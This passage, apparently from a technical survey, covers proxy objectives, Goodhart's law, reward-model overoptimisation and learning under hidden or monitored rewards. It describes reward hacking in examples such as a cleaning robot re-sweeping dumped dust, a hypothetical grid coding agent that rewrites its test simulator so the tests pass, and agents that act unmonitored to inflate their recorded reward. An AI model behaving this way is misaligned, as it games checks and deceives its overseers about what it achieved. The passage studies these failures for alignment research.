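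Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose worst regret on any level is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta\, G(\pi;\theta).$$

The corner-seeking mouse does worst on levels where the cheese is not in the corner, and its regret there is close to 1 however rare those levels are. By the second theorem, a policy within $\epsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\epsilon$ of the best score on any mixture of the levels. This is because an agent that can see which level it is in could in principle play each one perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\epsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\epsilon$ on every level, and therefore on any mixture of them.

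The experiments used three sets of small mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels mostly had three keys and ten chests, so every key was worth collecting, while the test levels had ten keys and three chests. The share of training levels that distinguished the goals ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and the researchers also tried 0 and 100%. They tested the trained agents on 256 levels that distinguished the goals.

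One study compared ordinary training on randomly generated small mazes with two regret-based methods. PLR⊥ stores high-regret mazes and replays them, and ACCEL also makes random edits to the stored mazes. The study ran each method twice, first using the best return so far as an estimate of the maximum, then using the exact maximum, which a graph algorithm can calculate for mazes this small.

Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of the levels separated the goals, but 1% was enough in the dish mazes. In the corner mazes, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact maximum was robust in all three sets at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. When no levels separated the goals, the adversary had none to find, and the main version of ACCEL couldn't create them with its edits. A variant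 that could create them prevented the wrong goal even then.

The estimate of the maximum made a large difference in the key mazes, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the best return so far as the estimate. A mouse rarely earns a high return by chance in a maze with only three chests, so the estimated maximum stayed too low and the adversary passed over the levels that the mouse most needed. ACCEL's greater freedom to choose levels seems to have made this worse, since the same estimate affected PLR⊥ less. The best results therefore came where a short calculation gives the true maximum, and designers of more complex tasks will seldom have such a calculation.

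Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward function is correct on the rare levels where the goals lead to different behaviour. If a designer wrote the rewards with ordinary mazes in mind, mistakes are most likely on these rare levels, and the adversary would concentrate training there.

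## Proxy objectives and how optimisation separates them from the target

A proxy is a measurable objective that a designer uses in place of the target. The surrogate rewards for temporal formulas were proxies, and so is any score the owner of the unseen room can give her cleaning robot. She can't observe the floor, so she might reward the robot for the weight of dust in its bin. On an ordinary day, a heavier bin means a cleaner floor.

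A proxy and its target have diverged when the proxy score rises or holds while the target score falls or stalls. For a cleaning robot scored on the weight of dust in its bin, this happens if the bin gets heavier every week and the floor stays as dirty as it was. A proxy can also exaggerate progress without diverging. If the dust doubles and the floor gets only slightly cleaner, the owner will overestimate the improvement, but the robot is still helping her.

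### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. It is now usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms behind the law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished.

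In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise in the proxy. If the owner tries many robots and keeps the one with the heaviest bin, she is partly selecting for a scale that reads too high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation leaves the range in which proxy and target were correlated. Among robots with ordinary brushes, more dust in the bin means a cleaner floor, but a robot with very stiff brushes fills its bin with carpet fibres. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than selection on noise, because the behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

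In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the target but does not cause it, so raising the proxy directly does not improve the target. For example, if a cleaning robot earns points for the weight of what it collects, pouring flour into its bin raises the score without making the floor cleaner. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent games the proxy to serve its own goal. The robot might tip its bin onto the floor and sweep up the same dust again to earn more points.

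That last behaviour is reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on a proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. An agent can find such a trick by trial and error, without any wish to deceive. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour in *AI Finds A Way*, and they consider models trained by reinforcement learning exceptionally prone to reward hacking. They mention a household robot that is meant to minimise visible clutter and might hide things under tables. Because they picked the accounts for being surprising, the collection can't show how common such behaviour is.

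### Keeping the best of 1,000

Selection on noise is the easiest mechanism to calculate. Suppose a designer generates 1,000 candidate designs. Each has a target value $X$ and a measurement error $Z$, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The designer sees only the proxy $X+Z$ and keeps the candidate with the highest $X+Z$.

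The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average. The proxy's standard deviation is $\sqrt2$, so the winner's expected proxy score is $3.24\sqrt2 \approx 4.6$. For normal variables with mean zero, the expected target value at a proxy score of $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,s = \frac{s}{2},$$

so the winner's expected target value is about 2.3. Half of the apparent gain is error. A designer who could see the target would have got 3.24.

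The proxy score here overstates how good the winner is, but it hasn't diverged from the target, because a larger pool of candidates would still produce a better winner. *Embedded Agency* calls this form the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes" and halve the score. Halving every score corrects the designer's expectations but doesn't change the ranking, so she still picks the same candidate.

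The result depends heavily on the shape of the error's distribution. The table repeats the calculation for errors with heavier tails, which means that very large errors are less rare:

| Distribution of the error | Proxy, best of 1,000 | Target, best of 1,000 | Proxy, best of a million | Target, best of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 5.5 | 1.4 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
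| Student's t, two degrees of freedom | 40 | 0.12 | 1,250 | 0.004 |

The Laplace errors have the same variance as the normal ones, but with them the target levels off at 1.4 however many candidates the designer tries. The errors in the last row are typically not much larger than the normal errors (half are smaller than 0.82 in size, against 0.67 for the normal errors). But the chance of an error above $t$ falls only as $1/(2t^2)$, so large errors are common enough to remove about 95% of the gain from picking the best of 1,000 candidates. With a million candidates, nearly all of the remaining gain disappears.

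Suppose the winning score is 40. It might consist of a target value of 0 and an error of 40, or a target value of 4 and an error of 36. An error of 36 is only about 1.4 times as likely as an error of 40, but a target value of 4 is about 3,000 times less likely than a target value of 0. The score is therefore almost entirely error and gives almost no information about the candidate's target value.

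The result depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the target's. If the target had the same heavy-tailed distribution as the error, the top candidate would have an expected proxy score of about 56 and, by symmetry, an expected target value of 28. It would be a real discovery about half the time and a measurement failure otherwise.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove in a general setting that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. An error that is independent of the target can remove all the benefit of selection, but the selected candidate can be worse on average than a random one only if the error is related to the target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign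 Goodhart's law* therefore gives a formal account that does not assume independence.

### Reward-model overoptimisation

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how performance on the target changes as a language model scores higher on such a proxy.

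Asking people for the target score at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the target instead. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and recorded the gold score throughout.

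They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. To compare them, the researchers measured how far each new policy $\pi$ had moved from the initial policy $\pi_0$, using

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right],$$

which is zero if the policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ favours outputs that were rare under $\pi_0$. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold scores fitted these curves:

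$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and by $d = \alpha/\beta$ the formula gives no gain. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, while performance on the target falls.

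Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it at 60,000 and found that it still held. Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but it didn't overoptimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

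The fall also means that the proxy can't have been the target plus independent normal noise, because the target would then have kept rising with the proxy, as it does in the first row of the table. Either the errors had a different distribution or another of Goodhart's mechanisms was at work.

These results are for GPT-3-style models from 2022, and the "target" was a neural network that may have shared flaws with the models trained to imitate it. Two newer results support the general pattern but do not test the formulas for the curves. Dharna and colleagues report that later foundation models, trained on data from across the internet, still game their objectives and can do so in more capable ways. A theorem from 2026, discussed below, gives conditions under which a little optimisation helps but a lot does harm.

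### Why a penalty on departure can fail

A common safeguard is to subtract a multiple of the KL from the reward, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. Training settled sooner, but the gold score at any given KL was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

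With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty may not restrain the policy at all. For example, with the errors from the last row of the table, a starting policy's outputs might average 0 on both proxy and target. A new policy could behave exactly like the starting policy 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise pick an output with a proxy score above 10,000. The starting policy produces such outputs with a probability of about 1 in 200 million, and their proxy scores average about 20,000.

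The average proxy score rises from 0 to about 20. But the KL is only about

$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{5\times10^{-9}} - 0.001 \approx 0.011,$$

because the policy changes its behaviour so seldom. Even a penalty of 100 per unit of KL would cost it just 1.1. The target's average stays at practically 0, since the huge scores come from errors. With normal errors, a KL of 0.011 could raise the average proxy score by 0.21 at most, and half of that would be real.

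A larger KL penalty doesn't help. If the policy raises its threshold to a million and exceeds it once in 100,000 outputs, its average score still rises by 20, and the KL falls to about 0.00016. The penalty grows with the logarithm of how rare an output originally was, while the score grows much faster, so the policy can always find outputs rare and extreme enough for the gain in score to outweigh the penalty.

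In this example the policy merely fails to improve, but the result would be worse if the extreme outputs were harmful. The argument also depends on the score having no upper limit. If the designer caps the proxy at 10, behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 outputs can add at most about 0.01 to the average, so the penalty may work.

### Leaving out things that matter

The robot's owner might measure everything she rewards without error and still get a bad result because she left something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the objective. More of any attribute is better, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The robot maximises the proxy and gives no weight to anything else.

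Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and want the sum of the four to be high. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below 0. The total is 16. As the system shifts resources evenly toward revenue and engagement, which it is rewarded for, the total rises to a maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy, which is the sum of revenue and engagement, can still grow from 10 to 14.1 if the system runs diversity and well-being down to 0. That leaves the designers with a total of 14.1, less than the 16 they started with.

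The loss is limited in this case because the attributes have a lower bound. Suppose instead that two attributes, $a$ and $c$, have no lower bound and must satisfy $e^a + e^c \le 2$. The highest possible total is 0, at $a = c = 0$. Raising $a$ to 0.5 forces $c$ down to −1.05, and raising it to 0.69 forces $c$ down to −5.07. The proxy $a$ can never exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, but as it approaches that value, $c$ falls without limit.

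Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for every incomplete proxy of the kind they consider, whichever attributes it mentions, under two conditions. First, the world can't change very far in any direction without becoming impossible or undesirable (formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set). Second, some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. The idea of the proof is that the robot eventually uses up all the slack in the resource constraint. After that, it can raise the mentioned attributes only by taking from the unmentioned ones, and past some point no gain in the proxy makes up for that loss.

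Both the indifference and the competition for resources are strong assumptions. On a real website, users might leave if the community deteriorated, which would reduce revenue. Optimising revenue would then partly protect the community, even though the objective neglects it. That protection is unreliable because it lasts only as long as the system has no other way to make money.

### Paying for a means as if it were an end

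An objective can also include the right things but give them slightly wrong values. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state environment to show how small an error may be enough to cause misalignment. The agent is usually in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can try to reach a means state, where the reward is $-1$ per step, and each attempt succeeds with probability $\epsilon$. Once at the means state, it can stay indefinitely or move on to the end state, where the reward is $M$. After the end state, it returns to the common state.

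Let $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 over these 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that stays at the means earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

People often find it good to be close to a goal, and a reward function may reflect that. The value of a state is how much better the agent's long-run prospects are from there than from elsewhere. If the common state has value 0, the end has a value of 99.03 and the means has one of 97.06, since the end is only a step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value to degree $\beta$ if it amounts to $(1-\beta)$ times the true reward plus $\beta$ times the value. With these numbers, the agent faces the following choice:

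| Degree of conflation | Proxy per step, staying at the means | Proxy per step, moving on | True reward per step of the better-paid policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1% | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 3% | 1.94 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Between 2% and 3%, the agent's behaviour changes from the best available to the worst. The agent can be at the means all the time but at the end for at most about 1% of the time, so an error in the reward for the means counts about a hundred times as much as the same error in the reward for the end.

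The theorem states that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the proxy's best policy is the worst one for the target if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. Comparing the two averages shows that $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$ are sufficient. For a conflation of 1%, these conditions require an end worth more than 90,000 and a chance below 1 in 300 of leaving the common state. Given these conditions, and because the theorem covers only the three-state example, it doesn't imply that a 1% error is this harmful in most environments. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They expect problems wherever the agent can't often revisit the rewarding states but can easily return to some unrewarding state on the way to them.

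Such errors can arise naturally when people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, because they tend to choose the one that ends in a more promising position. The standard method of reward learning assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip. If they also count the prospects at the end, and the clips are single steps from the same state, the method learns the value function instead of the reward. In the three-state example, treating this value function as the reward produces the worst policy whenever $M$ is above about 1.01.

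In a similar case, a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent with a learned reward function on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Designers who write rewards by hand can make the same mistake when they reward progress to speed up learning. They can avoid it with a method that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999, which rewards each gain in closeness to the goal and subtracts the same amount for each loss, with an adjustment for discounting. An agent then gains nothing by going back and forth.

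### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to communicate to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and the agent then learns everything about its environment and maximises the proxy.

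They measure the result against two baselines. The first is the value of a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as a randomly initialised neural network controlling a robot's joints, which makes the robot fall over and do little harm. The second is the value of competently maximising an arbitrary objective, which may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two, so catastrophe in this model comes from competently pursuing the wrong objective.

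Let $q$ stand for the value of expertly pursuing an arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation, and let $p$ be the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome it aimed for. If the agent avoids catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right)$$

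bits of information about the designer's true preferences.

A simple case explains the formula. Suppose all outcomes are divided at random into $1/p$ groups and only one group is attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will bring about whatever the proxy ranks highest in the attainable group, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in nearly all of the groups. The expression in brackets is roughly the requirement for getting one group right, and the designer has to meet it $1/p$ times.

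With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $q$ at one in a million and $p$ at one in a billion, the requirement is about 9 billion bits. A yes-or-no comparison supplies at most one bit, so meeting the requirement this way would take about 100,000 times as many comparisons as Gao and colleagues used to train a reward model. But 9 billion bits is only about a gigabyte, and the text used to train language models is also evidence of what people want. The paper supposes a far larger requirement, in which describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer would need millions or billions of such descriptions.

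The conclusion also depends on the true rewards of different outcomes being independent, so that knowing one outcome is bad doesn't help predict whether similar ones are. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into categories whose members are equally good. The formula then applies to whole categories, and $p$ becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable one. They argue that this chance may be as low as before. But if a designer could describe a broad, safe category that the agent can almost always reach, such as "the power grid keeps running much as it does now", $p$ would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to about nine bits. The theorem is therefore alarming only if no such category exists, which is hard to judge because a category that sounds safe may contain outcomes the designer didn't think of.

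One example shows how optimisation could separate a proxy from its target. A coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. These two tricks are easy to forbid once they are known, but it is difficult to list all the others beforehand.

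### What each remedy needs to know

Every remedy needs some information about the unseen target. If the designer knew nothing about the target, it might be the exact opposite of the proxy, and then any optimisation of the proxy would do harm. The remedies differ in how much information they need and how hard it is to get.

Early stopping requires knowing roughly where the target peaks. On the website, it peaks when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy keeps rising smoothly past that point, so designers who watch only revenue and engagement have no reason to stop there. If measuring the target is expensive but possible, they can measure it a few times to locate the peak. They can also use the smooth trends that Gao and colleagues found to predict a large reward model's peak from those of smaller models. If nobody can measure the target, designers have to guess when to stop, though stopping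 much too early still keeps part of the gain if the target rises at first.

Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information above zero, some proxy with no more than that amount beats the best uninformed policy, provided the agent optimises it gently enough. This assumes that some of the equally good uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem shows that a suitable degree of optimisation exists but doesn't specify what it is.

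Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) also limits optimisation, by picking at random from, say, the top 10% of candidates. No candidate becomes more than ten times as likely as it was, so expected harm is at most ten times what it was under the original distribution. The designer has to trust the source of the candidates but needs to know much less about the proxy's errors. In the selection example, if the errors are normal, a random pick from the top 10% has an expected target value of about 1.24, compared with 2.3 for the top candidate. If the errors have the heavy tail, the values are about 0.75 and 0.12. Picking at random therefore loses nearly half the gain in the first case and multiplies it by about six in the second. A designer who doesn't know the tail can't tell which case applies, and can learn little from past errors about errors larger than any so far, but I expect most designers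 would find the possible loss acceptable.

Using several proxies helps if their errors are independent. If the designer averages four measurements with independent normal errors, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected target value of 2.9, compared with 2.3 with one measurement. If all four measurements contain the same error, the expected value is still 2.3. The designer therefore has to know how the errors are related, and she can't learn this from how well the proxies agree.

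*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the designer's intention by a large collection of requirements, each with its own way of measuring losses, range of situations and threshold for an acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do in ordinary traffic, and another to avoid collisions in dangerous situations. If the losses were averaged together, the car could make up for bad responses to rare hazards by imitating routine driving more closely. Under the proposal, the car gets no credit for doing better on a requirement it already meets.

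Alignment then becomes a question of generalisation. The system trains on some of the requirements, and the designer tests it on unseen ones drawn at random from the same collection. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1, and the designer draws 120 new requirements and tests each on 35 new examples, for 4,200 examples in all. According to one of the theorems, a system that violates more than 5% of the whole collection by a margin above 0.1 then has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This holds however complicated the system is, as long as nobody uses the test results to modify it.

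The guarantee covers only the collection of requirements. If the designer never thought of carpets, the collection may contain nothing about them, and adding many near-copies of the dust requirement won't help. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements, but they warn that it might share the learner's blind spots. They also leave open how many training requirements a system needs before it can be expected to meet the rest. Someone must also be able to measure the loss on each example, which rules out a score like the patrol's because no finite record can determine it.

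A revisable objective requires the least information in advance, because the designer only has to know what matters most at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the website example, sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers should reward revenue and engagement at first. When all four attributes equal 5, their sensitivities are also equal, and the designers should switch the system off.

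They prove that updating the proxy in this way keeps improving the total until the most sensitive attributes are level. This requires the system to change the world slowly compared with how often people update its objective, to avoid wasting resources, and not to interfere with the updates. If it could waste resources freely, the only safe choice in the worst case would be to switch it off immediately. The designers also have to observe the attributes they left out of the proxy to find out that diversity and well-being have fallen to 5.

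## Divergence that no available feedback can reveal

The website's designers could correct their proxy because they could observe what it left out, but the owner of the empty room can't look at her floor. Two targets are **indistinguishable** if every observation anyone can make has the same probability whichever target is right, but the targets score things nobody observes differently. An agent's record will then look the same whether it does well by one target or badly by the other.

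### Two rooms with the same log

Suppose the robot's bin gains 100 grams of dust every night. This could happen in a room where 100 grams settle each day and the robot collects all of it, or in a room where 200 grams settle and the robot collects half and pushes the rest behind a cupboard. The same nightly routine deserves full marks in the first room but poor marks in the second.

Ten more years of bin weights wouldn't tell the owner which room she has, and neither would a more accurate scale. The robot could try something new, such as a second pass each night, but if it can't reach behind the cupboard, the second pass collects nothing in either room. The definition requires this of everything the robot might do. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two rooms, then for every policy $\pi$ and every possible record $h$,

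$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{M_1}(h) = \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{M_2}(h).$$

By Bayes' rule, a record changes the odds between two hypotheses only by the ratio of these probabilities, which here is always 1. If the owner starts out 70% confident that the floor is clean, she should still be 70% confident ten years later. An alarm based on the log can't help her either, because if it goes off for 90% of dirty floors, it also goes off for 90% of clean ones.

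In the empty room, even an endless log would not reveal the difference. This problem is distinct from that of the patrol's owner, whose log never ended, and from the pair of environments where PAC learning failed, since a long enough log would have revealed the difference between them.

### Rewards that a monitor hides

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the framework in which a separate monitor either shows the agent its reward or returns a blank. The monitor has its own state, which the agent can influence, for example by pressing a button or working near a sensor. The monitor may also penalise the agent for being watched, but it never changes the reward the environment generates.

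An agent must decide how to treat rewards it doesn't see, and the obvious choices go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. Going from B to A gives a reward of −10, and coming back gives 2. Going from B to C and back gives rewards of 1 and −1, so the best plan is to move between B and C for a total of zero. The agent sees a reward only if it asks to be monitored, which carries no penalty. If it counts unseen rewards as zero, it can go to A unmonitored, ask for monitoring on the way back, and record a total of 2 per round trip when the true total is −8.

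Parisi and colleagues found similar behaviour on a nine-cell grid where the goal was worth 1, penalty cells were worth −10 and each monitored step subtracted 0.2. Agents that counted blank rewards as 0 walked over the penalty cells unmonitored. Agents that counted blank rewards as 1 never went to the goal, because they could wander unmonitored and count 1 for every step. Agents that skipped blank rewards when learning ended up always seeking monitoring, because they had learned nothing about acting without it.

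What worked was a table of the average reward seen so far for each state and action, which the agent consults whenever it gets a blank. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy under three conditions:

- The agent can get from any combination of environment state and monitor state to any other.
- With endless exploration, the monitor eventually shows every environment reward.
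- The monitor is truthful, so whatever it shows is the true reward.

Even then, exploration is harder than usual. Optimism, which Perez and colleagues' algorithm relied on, can fail. In the grid with the monitoring button from *Beyond Optimism*, an optimistic agent gives the same high value to a small coin nearby and a large one further away, so it takes the nearer one and never presses the button.

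If the second condition fails, several reward functions may fit everything the agent could ever see. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls a problem **solvable** if some policy is optimal for all of these functions. A problem is **unsolvable** if no policy is, so the agent can never know whether its policy is optimal. It is **hopeless** if every policy is optimal for at least one of the functions, as when the monitor only returns blanks.

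### Assuming the worst

An agent in an unsolvable problem still has to act. Kazemipour and colleagues have it aim for the **minimax-optimal** policy, the one with the best result in the worst case that the observations allow:

$$\pi_\downarrow \in \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r' \in [r]} V^\pi_{r'} .$$

Here $[r]$ is the set of reward functions that the agent can't tell apart. Lowering a hidden reward never raises the value of any policy, so the same reward function in $[r]$ is the worst case for every policy. It assigns the lowest possible value to every reward that the agent can never see.

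Suppose a robot crosses a room with two rows of three tiles. It starts at the top left and earns 1 on reaching the top right. A rug covers the top middle tile, and the monitor never shows the reward for stepping there. Every other tile is worth 0, the robot never steps on a tile twice, and each further step reduces rewards by 10%. Crossing the rug takes two steps and is worth $h + 0.9$, where $h$ is the hidden reward. The detour through the bottom row takes four steps and is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$. If rewards can lie anywhere between −10 and 1, the minimax-optimal policy takes the detour.

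| True reward on the rug | Crossing the rug | Detour | Effect of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −9.1 | 0.729 | saves 9.829 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.729 | costs 0.171 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.729 | costs 1.171 |

If the rug is harmless, a cautious robot loses reward by avoiding it on every run and never finds out, because even a million crossings wouldn't reveal the rug's reward. The range of rewards the designer considers possible therefore matters a great deal. If rewards can't fall below −0.1, crossing is best whatever the rug's reward is, so the problem is solvable even though that reward stays hidden. Kazemipour and colleagues call any problem with a never-visible reward unsolvable, which is stricter than necessary here. If rewards can fall to −0.5, the worst-case rule chooses the detour again. But the detour could then earn 1.171 less than the best choice, while crossing could earn at most 0.329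 less. A designer who minimised the largest possible shortfall, or regret, as in the maze experiments, would send the robot across the rug.

In practice an agent also has to work out which rewards are hidden for good. If it has tried an action 1,000 times and seen only blanks, it can be 95% confident that the chance of seeing the reward is below 0.3%, but it can't conclude that the chance is zero. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In some it pursues the minimax-optimal policy, and in others it goes looking for rewards it hasn't yet seen. They prove that, with high probability, its policy falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the minimax-optimal value on at most about

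$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

steps, apart from logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the maximum length of an episode and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If a reward shows up half as often, the bound doubles, and they show that this dependence is essentially unavoidable. So a reward that appears once in a billion attempts is, for any realistic robot, as good as hidden. The bound itself is of little practical use, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ alone is ten billion. In their experiments, they tuned the algorithm's settings by hand.

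The researchers tested the algorithm in 2025 on a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and several cells whose rewards the agent could never see. The agent could press a button to turn on the monitor, which showed it the other rewards, but it lost 0.2 for each step the monitor was on. Averaged over 30 runs, the algorithm reached the minimax-optimal policy, even in a version where the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time while on. An earlier algorithm kept walking into the hidden cells because it never corrected its random initial estimates for them. On 48 benchmark problems, the new algorithm did clearly better on 43 and about equally well on five. When the researchers supplied the details of how the 5% monitor worked in advance, the new algorithm needed about 30% fewer steps.

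The hidden cells in the grid were worth −10, so the test was bound to favour caution. The paper's illustration shows that caution can also miss a larger reward. An agent can go up to gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which might be a snake or a chest worth more than the gold. After enough attempts, it rules out going left, even if the chest is there.

### How fast the losses grow

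**Partial monitoring** is the study of repeated decisions in which the feedback may not reveal how well each decision turned out. The basic version has finitely many actions and outcomes. In each round the agent chooses an action and the world produces an outcome. The agent then suffers a loss it may not see and receives a signal that depends on both the action and the outcome. Regret after $T$ rounds is measured against the best single action.

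Gábor Bartók and colleagues set out the theory in *Partial monitoring—classification, regret bounds, and algorithms* (2014). The central theorem is that, apart from logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret of the best possible method in such a game is either zero or grows as $\sqrt T$, $T^{2/3}$ or $T$.

The empty room can be written as a game in the last class. Each day the floor is dusty or clean, and the robot either sweeps or rests. It loses 1 if it rests on a dusty day or sweeps on a clean one, since needless sweeping wears out the floor, and it never gets any signal. Suppose it sweeps on a share $f$ of the days. If every day is dusty, it loses $(1-f)T$, and if every day is clean, it loses $fT$. The best single action would have lost nothing in either case, so whatever program the robot runs, its regret is at least $T/2$ in one of them, which is half a million mistakes over a million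 days.

Small changes to the rules move the game into the other classes:

| What changes | Worst-case regret | Order of size for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping a clean floor does no harm | 0 | 0 |
| After sweeping, the bin shows whether the floor was dusty | grows as $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |
| Only a separate inspection, which always costs 1, shows whether the floor was dusty | grows as $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
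| Nothing shows whether the floor was dusty | grows as $T$ | 1,000,000 |

The theorem depends on whether the agent can work out the difference in loss between two competing actions from how often it receives each signal. On average, sweeping loses $1 - 2d$ more than resting, where $d$ is the share of dusty days. The robot can estimate $d$ if its signal reveals dusty days, but if the signal is always blank, the robot can learn nothing about $d$ and the game is hopeless.

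The action that produces the signal also matters. If the signal comes from sweeping, the robot learns while taking one of the two actions that might be best anyway. If it comes from an inspection that is never the best choice, the robot gives up reward for every observation. After $m$ inspections its estimate of $d$ is off by roughly $1/\sqrt m$, which could lose it about $T/\sqrt m$ in reward over the whole period. The total loss, $m + T/\sqrt m$, is smallest at $m = (T/2)^{2/3}$. Over a million days, that is about 6,300 inspections and a total loss of about 19,000.

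A problem is "hopeless" here if a single important comparison is impossible for the agent, which is a weaker condition than in monitored decision processes. A robot may see the effects of 99 actions perfectly, but if the hundredth might be better and the robot can never tell, its worst-case regret still grows in proportion to time. The room with the rug would be hopeless in this sense if the robot had to cross it every day.

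### Evaluators who see part of what happened

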